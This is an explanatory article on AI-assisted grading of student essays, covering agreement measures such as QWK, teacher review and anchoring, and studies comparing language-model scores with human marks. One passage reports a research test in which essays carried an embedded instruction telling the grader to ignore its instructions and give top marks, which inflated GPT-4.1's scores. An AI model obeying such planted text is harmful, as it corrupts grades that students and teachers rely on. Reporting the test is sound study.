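# AI-Assisted Grading of Student Writing and How Well Teachers Catch Its Errors

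## How AI marking works and how its accuracy is measured

In AI-assisted grading, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, proposes a score or written comments for a student's work, and a teacher checks them before the student sees them. The practice combines automated essay scoring, which researchers began in the 1960s, with ordinary classroom marking, in which one teacher reads the essays alone. An AI grader is any tool that uses a language model to propose a score or comments, whether it is a general chatbot used on its own or a commercial product with a model inside it.

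Language models make mistakes in marking, as people do, so AI-assisted grading usually relies on a teacher to check the marks and make the final decision. How well this works depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the teacher notices.

### From assignment to released grade

Suppose a teacher asks a class to argue for or against a later start to the school day, and writes or borrows a rubric, the set of criteria and score levels for marking the work. A holistic rubric gives one overall score, say from 1 to 6, while an analytic rubric gives separate scores for traits such as argument, organisation and grammar.

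The model receives a prompt, which is a set of instructions, along with the rubric and the student's essay. Some products have a built-in prompt that is hidden from the teacher, while with a plain chatbot the teacher writes it. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main types. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task. A few-shot prompt adds worked examples, such as three essays with the scores they deserve, to give the model a concrete standard. A chain-of-thought prompt requires the model to write out its reasoning before the score. A teacher or vendor can also use self-consistency, which means running the same essay several times and keeping the most frequent score.

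Small changes in a prompt's wording, or a different order of examples, can produce meaningfully different output, and Xiong and colleagues argue that such a prompt is itself a source of measurement error. They point out that no testing body would use a rubric for human markers without specifying it carefully and trying it out first, and they want the same for prompts. Most users instead adjust the wording by trial and error until the output looks acceptable.

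The model returns a score, usually with a justification and comments for the student. The model also generates the justification, which may not match the score. The teacher reads the proposal, accepts or changes the score, edits the comments, and releases the grade. The gradebook then holds only the final score. Unless the software also stores the AI's score, nobody can later calculate the override rate, which is the share of AI scores that the teacher changed.

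Reviewing the AI's marking properly takes time, and saving time is the main reason to use the tool. Joann Purcell, a maths teacher near Chicago, told NPR that having to look for mistakes in AI-written maths questions meant "I might as well just write the question myself" (Michigan Public, *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet*, 2026). Similarly, a teacher who reads every essay as closely as before, and then reads the AI's proposal too, does more work on scoring and can save time only on writing comments.

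### Comments, classroom grades and state tests

How serious an error is depends on what the marking is for. If a comment on a first draft gets the student's argument wrong, the student can ignore it or ask about it. A wrong grade on a final essay goes into a record that may affect course placement or university admission, and the student may never learn that it was wrong.

For state tests and other large examinations, testing organisations have traditionally trained their raters, given each high-stakes essay to two of them, and sent it to a more experienced third rater if the two scores differed by more than one point. The organisation also uses the paired scores to check how consistent its raters are, and retrains any rater who keeps disagreeing with the others. On the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, a scoring engine replaced the second rater, and a person settled any disagreement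 of more than one point.

On a state test, two human raters score each essay independently. In a classroom, one teacher scores each essay once, so there is no second score to compare it with. An AI grader supplies a second score, which most classroom essays have never had, but the teacher normally sees it before settling on a grade.

### From Project Essay Grade to language models

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut who had taught high school English, began Project Essay Grade, an essay-scoring program, in late 1964. Page argued in 1966 that computers could score essays and published results in 1968. Page also predicted that a computer's scores would one day correlate better with each human judge's scores than the other human judges' scores did, and the field still uses a form of this standard. Computer time was too expensive for practical use, and Page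 put the project aside for about two decades.

Cheap desktop computers revived the idea in the 1990s. The Intelligent Essay Assessor scored its first undergraduate essays in 1997, IntelliMetric went on sale in 1998, and Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, put its e-rater engine into commercial use in 1999. The basic procedure was the same throughout. Developers took essays that people had already scored and used a program to measure surface features, such as the number of words, the number of subordinate clauses or the ratio of capital to small letters. They then fitted a statistical model relating those features to the human scores and applied it to new essays.

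Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the best-known critic of these engines. In 2012 he showed that e-rater could score long, pretentious essays higher than well-written ones. Two years later he and students at MIT and Harvard built the BABEL generator, which produces grammatical nonsense, and reported that its essays also scored well. He concluded that the engines "cannot read meaning, and they cannot check facts". In 2018 Australian education ministers dropped a plan to mark the national writing test by machine, persuaded in part by reports he wrote for a teachers' union there.

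Language models removed the training step. A general-purpose model needs only a rubric, an essay and a prompt, so a teacher can set one up in minutes for an assignment that nobody has marked before. Perelman's tricks exploited engines that counted features, and they may not work the same way on models that respond to what a text means. Under the older procedure, however, developers could hold back some of the essays that people had scored for training and count how often the engine matched the raters. A teacher who writes a prompt for a new assignment has no such set of essays, and normally has no measure of the AI grader's accuracy.

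### How many teachers use it

Most teachers in the United States now use AI for some part of their work. RAND, a research institute, found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers used AI tools for planning or teaching in the 2023–24 school year. In surveys by the trade paper Education Week, the share of teachers using AI at work was 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). By November 2026, use had held steady for a year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Other polls found similar shares: 62% in June from Ipsos (2026) and 59% from Gallup (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

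Grading is one of teachers' less common uses of AI. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 US teachers with the Walton Family Foundation in April 2025, 16% used AI tools to grade at least once a month, compared with 37% who used them to prepare lessons. Overall use has barely changed since then, so the grading figure is probably still about right. Education Week (2025) reported a much higher figure from a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, in which 45% of teachers had used AI for grading tools. That survey, the basis for *Hand in hand*, counted any use during the 2024–25 school year, and "grading tools" may include quiz software that marks multiple-choice answers. Gallup's figure is the better guide to routine practice because it covers monthly use.

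British teachers use AI for marking less often, though more of them use it overall. The National Education Union's *State of education*, a survey of more than 9,000 teachers in English state schools in February 2026, found that 76% used AI tools for their work and 7% used them for marking. Among secondary teachers, the share using AI for marking rose from 6% to 10% in a year. A YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers found a similar share, 8%, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*.

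The widest international data are older, from a 2024 survey of teachers by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About a third of teachers used AI for work, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark students' work, which is roughly one teacher in twelve overall. Among teachers who used AI, the share who marked with it was much higher in some countries, with at least half doing so in Viet Nam, Türkiye and South Africa, and 85% in Uzbekistan. Heavy marking loads are one plausible reason teachers use AI this way, since 40% of teachers across the OECD said that too much marking was a source of stress.

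Measuring the accuracy of AI grading requires comparing scores. In Gallup's survey, 57% of teachers who grade with AI said it improved the quality of their grading and feedback, but this is the opinion of people who chose the tool.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers usually test an AI grader by giving it essays that people have scored and comparing the two sets of numbers. Four measures recur.

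Exact agreement is the share of essays on which the two raters give the same score. Adjacent agreement is the share on which their scores differ by at most one point, so it includes the exact matches. Mean difference is the average AI score minus the average human score, so a positive value means the AI is more lenient. These measures are easy to read, but all three can look good when the AI grader is useless.

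Suppose a teacher gives ten essays the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and an AI grader gives every essay a 3. The AI matches the teacher on five essays, so exact agreement is 50%. It is within a point on every essay except the one that earned a 1, so adjacent agreement is 90%. The teacher's average is 2.8 and the AI's is 3.0, a mean difference of +0.2. The AI gets these results even though it gives the best and worst essays the same score, which it could do without reading them.

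Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, exposes this. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement to expect if their scores had nothing to do with each other:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of score levels, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the teacher gave score i and the AI gave score j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, found by multiplying the number of essays the teacher scored i by the number the AI scored j, then dividing by the total number of essays. The weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the gap between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The divisor (k − 1)² cancels between the numerator and denominator, so hand calculations can leave it out. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values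 mean agreement worse than chance.

For the ten essays, the observed disagreement is the sum of the squared gaps. The essay with a 1 contributes 4, and the two essays with a 2 and the two with a 4 contribute 1 each, for a total of 8. The disagreement expected by chance is also 8, because the AI gives every essay a 3 and shuffling its scores among the essays changes nothing. So QWK = 1 − 8/8 = 0.

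Two more imaginary AI graders for the same ten essays show what each measure detects. One ranks them in the same order as the teacher but scores every essay one point too high. The other gives scores of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5.

| AI grader | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Mean difference | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every essay a 3 | 50% | 90% | +0.2 | 0 |
| Adds one point to every teacher score | 0% | 100% | +1.0 | 0.60 |
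| Gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 50% | 100% | +0.1 | 0.81 |

The grader that adds a point never matches the teacher but still gets a respectable QWK, because it puts the essays in the right order. A teacher who knew about the extra point could correct it by subtracting one from every score. The last grader has the same exact-agreement rate as the one that gives only 3s, but its scores are far more informative.

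An equivalent form of the formula explains the pattern. QWK equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together), divided by the sum of their variances (how spread out each set is) plus the square of the difference between their means. A grader whose scores never vary has zero covariance with any other grader, so its QWK is zero. Leniency increases the difference between the means, which increases the denominator and lowers QWK.

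QWK is hard to compare between studies because, for errors of the same size, it is higher when the essays vary more in quality. A national sample that runs from near-blank pages to polished essays will therefore tend to give a higher QWK than one honours class, even if the AI grader makes the same mistakes on both. Small samples also add noise. With ten essays, changing one score can move exact agreement by ten percentage points. A useful study reports at least QWK, the mean difference, the distribution of scores and who the students were. On these measures, the accuracy of current models varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of writing.

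### Human markers disagree too

All four measures describe how closely the AI's score agrees with a human score, so they reflect accuracy only to the extent that the human score is right. Competent markers often disagree. Two expert raters give exactly the same score to between 53% and 81% of essays, depending on the test, and scores within one point of each other to between 97% and 100%. A teacher marking alone, perhaps tired and using a home-made rubric, is probably less consistent than these experts.

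An exact agreement of 55% between an AI grader and a teacher may therefore be close to the best anyone could achieve on that task, or well short of it, and only a second human score can show which. Adjacent agreement is weak evidence either way, because human raters come close to 100% and the grader that gives only 3s reaches 90%.

Essays have no true score, so researchers measure accuracy in two main ways. Some have two people score every essay and check whether the machine agrees with each person as well as the two people agree with each other, which is a version of Page's old standard. Others average the two human scores and use the average as the reference.

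The choice of reference score can decide the result of a comparison between machines and human raters. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a large essay-scoring competition, alongside a demonstration by nine commercial vendors, and the investigators reported that the machines were as reliable as human raters. Critics pointed out that in four of the eight sets of essays, when two human raters disagreed, the organisers had taken the higher score as the correct one. A machine could learn to round up to match that rule, but a human rater, scoring one essay at a time, could not. Some vendors had also agreed to take part only if nobody ran statistical tests on the comparison.

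Even perfect agreement between human markers would not show that their scores measure good writing. In 2005 Perelman examined sample essays from the SAT, the American college entrance test, which human readers had scored. Longer essays got higher scores, and factual errors did not lower them. An engine that matched those readers exactly would have had the same two flaws.

When a teacher changes an AI's score from 3 to 2, the change may correct an error or replace one defensible score with another. Ordinary classroom records don't show which. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting grades they know are wrong and counting how many the teachers catch.

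### The teacher as reviewer

Automation bias and anchoring can both weaken a teacher's check on an AI's score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a teacher skims an essay because the software has already scored it. Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's own judgement toward a number already seen, whoever supplied it, as when a teacher reads the whole essay carefully and would have given it a 2, but settles on a 3 because the screen showed a 3. Making teachers spend longer on each essay might reduce automation bias, but it would do less about anchoring, for which the obvious remedy is to hide the AI's score until the teacher has chosen one. An experimenter can separate the two effects by showing the same number to two groups, as a machine's score to one and as a colleague's to the other.

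Anchoring also makes the records that schools might use to judge an AI grader less reliable. Teachers who see the AI's proposed grade before choosing the final one will tend to stay close to it, whether or not it is accurate, so high agreement between the two grades is partly a result of anchoring. A fair test needs grades from teachers who have not seen the AI's.

Teachers reviewing AI grades can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The override rate, the share of AI grades that teachers change, doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose an AI grader scores 100 essays and gets 20 wrong. One teacher corrects exactly those 20. Another also changes 20 grades, but corrects only 4 wrong ones and replaces 16 right ones with wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 20%, but the first releases no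 wrong grades and the second releases 32, which is 12 more than the AI grader would have produced without review.

Whether teachers can avoid this depends on which skill the task needs. A lay reviewer is a person who checks AI output without training in doing so, whatever their other expertise. By that definition most teachers are lay reviewers, even though they know the subject, the rubric and often the student, and have marked thousands of essays. That expertise should help them notice when a comment misdescribes an argument or a score ignores half of the rubric. It does not include knowing how language models tend to fail. For example, rewording a prompt can shift the scores, and a fluent justification may not be the reason for the score beside it.

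Only about four in ten US teachers say their school offers any AI training, according to Michigan Public's account of the Ipsos poll, and 41% of teachers in the UK survey had received none from their school, as Government Technology reported. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US teachers in early 2026, in which 58% said they got no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback. Among those who did get some, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice. General AI training differs from training to catch a model's errors, so these figures probably overstate how many teachers have practised catching them.

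A teacher who doesn't know that an AI grader can give every essay the same score could miss the fault in the grader that gives only 3s. If they review its scores one essay at a time, they will find nine out of ten within a point of their own judgement, and each 3 will look like a score a reasonable colleague might have given. The fault is visible only in the list of scores for the whole class, which the teacher would have little reason to check.

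## Comparisons of AI scores with teachers' scores

Comparing several hundred AI scores with human scores can reveal faults that a teacher checking one essay at a time would miss. Researchers have published dozens of these comparisons, with agreement ranging from chance level to nearly perfect, so no single number describes how accurate AI grading is. The more useful findings concern what raises or lowers agreement and which errors recur.

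### Two attempts to add up the evidence

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. QWK figures from 38 of the studies ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most were above 0.30, but many were below 0.70, the level that researchers at Educational Testing Service have recommended for automated scoring. For another 22 studies they had only correlations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 meaning a perfect match in pattern and 0 meaning no relationship.

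Results varied almost as much within single studies. In one 2024 study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays. A teacher who picks a chatbot and writes a prompt doesn't know where in a range like that the result will fall.

Li and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be higher with a newer model (GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5), a detailed rubric with example essays, and essays from a standard public collection. Agreement was lower on the smaller sets of ordinary classroom writing that teachers mark, which is discouraging for schools. Part of this gap may come from the measure, since QWK rises with the range of essay quality, which is often wider in public collections. Li and colleagues treat all three patterns as impressions because few studies varied these conditions in a controlled way. They had also planned to record whether each study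 used prompt engineering, but gave up because so many papers left it unclear.

They also chose not to calculate an overall average. Some studies reported only their best result, others an average and others a full range, so a pooled figure would have mixed best cases with typical ones. The evidence was already old when they collected it, as 32 of the studies used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5. Only three studies covered primary school pupils.

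Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, did pool results, but on a much narrower topic. Hardy collected 890 QWK values for the same ten short-answer questions, which come from a public scoring competition held more than a decade ago, and fitted a statistical model to see which factors were associated with higher or lower agreement. Schoolchildren wrote the answers, which are a few sentences long.

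Agreement between AI and human scores was lower on questions about a reading passage than on science questions. It was also lower for GPT-type models, which generate text one piece at a time, than for older models such as BERT. These older models process a whole passage at once, and developers normally train them on answers that people have already scored. Larger models did slightly better. How often human raters agreed on a question did not predict how well the models did on it.

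In one question, pupils had to name a trait of a character called Rose and support it with a detail from the story. Human raters agreed almost perfectly (QWK 0.97), while GPT-4 reached only 0.50 and the best specialised system 0.73. Pupils often wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describes a mood or an action in one scene, not a lasting trait. Human raters saw the difference easily, but Hardy found that language models often missed it, even with more detailed instructions and the full passage in the prompt. A teacher who read these answers would probably catch the mistake, since that requires knowledge of the subject, not of AI.

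Hardy's 890 values come from only eight studies, one of which supplied 360. Hardy asks readers to trust the direction of the effects but not their size. The search also found that 65 of the 75 papers that tested a model on these questions did not report QWK for all ten. Hardy argues that many left out the questions on which models did worst. If so, published accuracy figures for AI grading are probably too high on average.

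### School-leaving essays in Estonia

Individual studies that publish all their results avoid some of these problems. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays from a national trial run of Estonia's school-leaving exams in spring 2024. Two human assessors had scored each essay from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria, for a total out of 27.

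The researchers sent each essay to a model nine times, once for each criterion, with that criterion's official rubric and no worked examples. This kept one score from influencing the next. They then compared the AI's total with the average of the two assessors' totals. The table gives the mean difference, the average error (the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction) and the share of AI totals that fell within the range of the human scores.

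| Year group and model | Mean difference | Average error | Within human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9, GPT-4o | +0.46 | 2.66 | 67% |
| Year 9, o4-mini | 0.00 | 2.68 | 68% |
| Year 9, GPT-4.1 | +1.71 | 2.94 | 64% |
| Year 9, Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.11 | 2.95 | 61% |
| Year 9, Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 | 4.24 | 46% |
| Year 12, Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.73 | 3.35 | 55% |
| Year 12, GPT-4.1, stricter prompt | +4.27 | 4.69 | 39% |
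| Year 12, GPT-4.1 | +4.68 | 4.97 | 36% |

The o4-mini model was too generous about as often as it was too harsh, so its errors cancelled out to a mean difference of zero in the table, but its typical total was still 2.68 points away from the assessors'. Gemini 2.0 Flash was too harsh on year 9 and too generous on year 12. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be lenient with the older students, it still scored them 4.27 points too high, down from 4.68.

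Karjus and colleagues conclude that the AI's scores always stayed within the human range, but their own figures show that between 36% and 68% did. The range was also generous, because they summed the lower of the two human scores on each criterion for the bottom and the higher for the top, which made it wider than the gap between the two assessors' actual totals.

Another of their comparisons is biased against the AI. Their human standard is how far each of the two human assessors falls from the average of both. But each assessor's own score is half of that average, which makes the distance smaller. An AI as good as a third independent assessor would have a typical error against the average about 1.7 times as large as the human figure. Some of the gap between the AI and the assessors therefore comes from how the comparison is calculated.

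The human scores are not fully reliable either. In the real year 12 exam of 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third assessor because the first two scores differed too much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

Karjus and colleagues also trained a conventional scoring program on the assessors' scores to predict marks from features such as spelling corrections and word variety. On the language criteria, it matched or outperformed the language models, most clearly on punctuation, spelling and formatting. This fits Hardy's finding that systems trained on scored work still have an advantage, though few teachers have such a system for a new assignment.

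### The same models at three universities

The Estonian models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. The study used 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham, which academic staff had already marked out of 100 as part of students' degrees.

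The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best one for each model, and tested the models on the remaining 608. The highest QWK from any model or combination of models was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models put only 34% to 37% of assignments in the same degree class as the staff did.

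Models that are most accurate on mid-grade work would do better at universities where more of the work is mid-grade. Corsi and colleagues calculated that differences in the mix of grades explain only about 12% of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest comes from differences in accuracy on work of the same grade, which could be due to the assignments, the students' writing or the local marking conventions. One university's marks could also be less consistent, but the researchers could not test this because each assignment had only one final human mark. Published studies of psychology marking report correlations between two human markers from 0.47 to 0.93. The best AI correlation at Cambridge, 0.67, falls inside that range, and those at the other two universities are near or below its lower end.

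The prompts also affected each model differently. Changing the prompt moved Gemini's typical error from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, but GPT-5.4's only from 8.8 to 9.5. Including the university's full rubric made Gemini less accurate and made no real difference to the other two models. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that detailed rubrics went with better agreement in older studies.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested openly available models on three public essay collections. A full rubric helped when the model gave one overall score. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it raised agreement with human scores (QWK) from 0.53 to 0.60. When the model scored six traits of writing by English learners, the full rubric lowered QWK from 0.32 to 0.24, and a bare list of trait names worked better. The researchers suspect that long descriptions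 of many traits interfere with one another. A teacher who pastes in a longer rubric to make the grader more accurate may therefore make it less accurate, and could not tell without a set of human scores.

Corsi and colleagues found evidence against the common suggestion of using a second model to check the first. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, when 19% would be expected if their errors were independent. Averaging the models' marks was no more accurate than using the best single model. Each assignment had only one human mark, so some of these shared errors could be cases where the models were right and the human marker was wrong. But the models agreed with one another most at the university where they agreed with staff least, so their agreement is poor evidence that a mark is correct.

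How closely AI scores match human scores can depend heavily on the type of work. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers on several kinds of university physics work. On structured questions, the models ranked answers in roughly the same order as the markers did, with rank correlations above 0.6, although the answers came from earlier AI models, not students. On scientific plots produced with computer code, the rank correlations were above 0.83. On 55 scripts of short essays, the models' rankings had almost no relationship to the markers'. The exact correlation for the essays is uncertain because the sample was small and marks were given in five-point steps, but the contrast with the other tasks is large.

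### A high correlation with a shifted scale

Among the recent studies, AI and teachers' scores agreed most closely on an exam that was mostly not essays. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model carry out long tasks by itself, to mark a midterm exam in computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The students wrote by hand in a mix of Arabic and English. After one instruction, the system divided 60 papers among ten copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and finished in about 45 minutes.

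AlGhamdi, who taught the course, also marked 20 of the papers without seeing the AI's grades. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.97. The AI's average was 12.13 out of 20, which was 0.68 marks higher than AlGhamdi's average of 11.45. On a typical paper, the AI's total was between 0.66 marks below AlGhamdi's and 2.01 marks above it.

AI scores can have a correlation of 0.97 with teachers' scores and still be consistently higher, because adding the same number of marks to every paper doesn't change the correlation. This does no harm when ranking students, but a grade usually depends on a fixed boundary, and two extra marks out of 20 can move a student over it. The mean difference shows how much higher the AI scores are on average, while a high correlation alone is weak evidence that the grades are right.

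The opposite can also happen. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who awards the same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match those of the deserved marks, but the best essay gets the lowest mark.

AlGhamdi's 0.97 also overstates how closely the AI and AlGhamdi agreed on written answers. Five of the 20 marks were for multiple-choice questions, where they agreed on 99 of 100 answers. On the questions that needed written explanation, QWK was between 0.65 and 0.73. On two questions about screen refresh rates, it fell to 0.26 and 0.15 because the AI gave marks to students who wrote correct definitions but did not answer the question.

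Before the comparison, AlGhamdi also rechecked the larger disagreements and revised 19 grades that looked wrong, raising eight human grades to match the AI. Each of those eight changes was worth at least half a mark, and together they narrowed the average gap by at least 0.2 marks. On a separate set of 15 papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the AI's scores were 1.18 marks too high. The revisions may all have been correct, but a marker who rechecks only the grades where the AI disagreed will find only mistakes whose correction brings the two sets of scores closer together.

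### Scores bunched in the middle

Several errors recur across models and years, and the most common is that AI graders avoid the ends of the scale. Corsi and colleagues found this in all three models at all three universities. The standard deviation of the AI's marks was between 46% and 83% of the standard deviation of the staff's marks. When staff put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average.

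The AI's grades were therefore fairly accurate near the middle of the scale but not at the ends. They were 1.7 marks too low for work that staff had marked from 60 to 64, 11.6 marks too high for work below 50, and 11.9 marks too low for first-class work (70 and above). Part of this pattern would appear with any imperfect grader. An assignment with a very high human mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker, so a second marker would tend to give it a lower mark. This cannot explain the narrow spread of the AI's marks.

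One prompt warned that language models tend to bunch marks in the middle of the scale and told the models to avoid this. It made no model more accurate and made Claude slightly less accurate.

Earlier studies had found the same thing on a smaller scale. In Lundgren's *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), GPT-4 marked 60 master's essays in social science and used a narrower range of grades than the human markers did. Kucia and colleagues found a narrower spread than the human one for nearly every trait they tested. Yeadon and colleagues found an exception when models marked physics essays without guidance, as the models were harsher and more variable than human markers. Showing the models marked examples brought their average close to the human one and made their spread narrower than the human one, but it did not improve their ranking of the essays, which was still almost unrelated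 to the human markers' ranking.

Bunching toward the middle of the scale causes the most trouble for the students a teacher most needs accurate information about. A student who is badly behind gets a grade that suggests a modest problem, and an outstanding student gets one that suggests competence.

### Grammar, length and style

AI graders are often harsher than people about grammar and spelling. Kucia and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 70B on 6,482 essays by learners of English, each scored on six traits from 1 to 5. On average, the model scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower than the human raters did, but it scored grammar 1.04 points lower and conventions such as spelling and punctuation 1.05 points lower. The average size of its grammar errors, ignoring direction, was 1.06 points, so nearly all of those errors were scores that were too low.

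Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, saw something similar with older models. Their models marked essays down for spelling and grammar mistakes, many of which human raters seemed to overlook. The human raters were not necessarily wrong, since a rater who knows that the writer is learning English may decide that an error that doesn't obscure the meaning should lower the score only slightly. Kucia and colleagues did not tell the model who the writers were, and they suggest that it may therefore have applied the standard of a fluent adult.

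The evidence on length is less consistent. Human raters often give longer essays higher scores. In a collection of 24,728 essays by American students, Kucia and colleagues found that the number of words had a correlation of 0.71 with the human score and 0.47 with Llama's. Compared with the human raters, the model therefore scored short essays relatively high and long ones relatively low. That is a fault if the longer essays were better, but not if the raters were rewarding length for its own sake. The pattern was reversed on the learners' essays, where the correlations were 0.18 for the human raters and 0.33 for the model. On a third collection, the two correlations were almost the same. A teacher cannot assume that an AI grader will be lenient or harsh on short essays without checking it on that kind of assignment.

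More worryingly, style was more closely related to the models' marks than to the staff's. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. Together with the university, these explained 39% of the variation in the models' averaged marks but only 11% of the variation in the staff's. Averaging three models accounts for some of that difference, but it was almost as large for each model separately. More complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable relationship with the staff's marks. A student could therefore raise an AI's mark by writing longer sentences, without improving the argument.

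In a small experiment, Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian year 12 task and then score them with the stricter prompt. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points, whereas no student essay had received full marks from both human assessors. No human scored the 20 essays, so they may have been excellent. Even so, when a model gives top marks to its own polished writing, someone who reads for content needs to check its grading.

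### One impression spread across several criteria

An analytic rubric is useful only if each score reflects its own criterion. Researchers call it a halo effect when a human rater raises every score a little because they like the essay overall. AI graders may do the same, but the evidence is indirect.

Lundgren gave GPT-4 four sets of grading instructions for the master's essays and found that which set it used had little effect on how well it agreed with the human markers. Lundgren concluded that the model was responding to general features of the writing rather than the criteria in the instructions. Seßler and colleagues found in *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) that the differences between models and teachers in overall ratings reappeared in each separate category. They took this as a sign of consistency, but a general impression applied to every category would produce the same result.

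Kucia and colleagues' results show that the effect has limits, because a model that scored every criterion from one general impression would not have marked cohesion accurately and grammar a full point too harshly on the same essays. A direct test would compare how closely the criterion scores correlate in the AI's marks and in the teachers' marks for the same essays, which a school could do with a spreadsheet.

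### Earlier essays and instructions inside the essay

When a teacher pastes a whole class's essays into one chat, the earlier essays and their scores remain part of the text the model works from. A run of weak essays might make the next one look better, or the model might stay close to the scores it has already given. Yeadon and colleagues found that a handful of example essays with scores attached shifted the average and spread of all the scores that followed, which shows that such material can have a strong effect.

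The researchers chose the examples in that experiment, so it does not show how large the effect is in an ordinary marking session. Corsi and colleagues prevented the problem by sending each assignment in a separate request. AlGhamdi's ten copies of Claude each marked five or six papers in one session, so earlier papers could have affected the scores of later ones. A teacher can avoid the problem by starting a new chat for every essay, or check for it by scoring a few essays again in a different order and seeing whether the scores change.

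An essay can also contain instructions to the grader. Karjus and colleagues added a sentence to each of 100 essays by year 9 students, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award the maximum score. GPT-4.1, whose prompt included no protection against this, raised the scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with increases ranging from 2 to 16 points. A teacher who reads the essay would see the sentence immediately unless the student had hidden it, for example in white text, but one who reads only the score and comments would probably not find out.

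### Explanations and the scores beside them

Teachers who check an AI's score will often start with the written explanation, because it is shorter than the essay. But the explanation may not match the score. For example, it may praise an argument that received a 2. The studies with direct evidence found this less often than one might expect. Kundu and Barbosa reported that the models' explanations generally fitted the scores they gave. AlGhamdi checked the AI's comments on 400 exam answers and judged 95% of them accurate. The comments were less reliable on hand-drawn diagrams, correctly identifying the mistake in only 3 of 11 answers that had lost marks. AlGhamdi was the only judge, and accurate comments are easier to produce on questions with known answers than on essays.

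The AI's comment can match its score even when the score is wrong. In five of the answers that AlGhamdi corrected, the AI gave credit because the right keyword was there, and gave the keyword as the reason in its comment, although the student had not understood the idea. A teacher could have found these mistakes only by reading the students' answers, because the comments and scores did not contradict each other.

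Corsi and colleagues asked each model to state how confident it was in each mark, but left the answers out of their analysis because they carried no useful information.

### Correcting a constant offset

Some of these errors are easy to fix once measured. If an AI grader is always about one point too harsh on grammar, a teacher can add a point to every grammar score. To estimate the offset, the teacher marks a random sample of essays before looking at the AI's scores, runs the AI grader on the same essays, and averages the differences between the AI and human scores (AI minus human). The teacher then subtracts that average from the AI's scores on the remaining essays.

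Kucia and colleagues' figures for grammar suggest how much correcting a model's average score could help. The model's QWK was only 0.20, but QWK penalises a difference in averages, and the model's scores averaged 1.04 points too low. Recalculating QWK from their figures without that offset gives about 0.49 (ignoring rounding to half points), so the model was ranking the essays moderately well.

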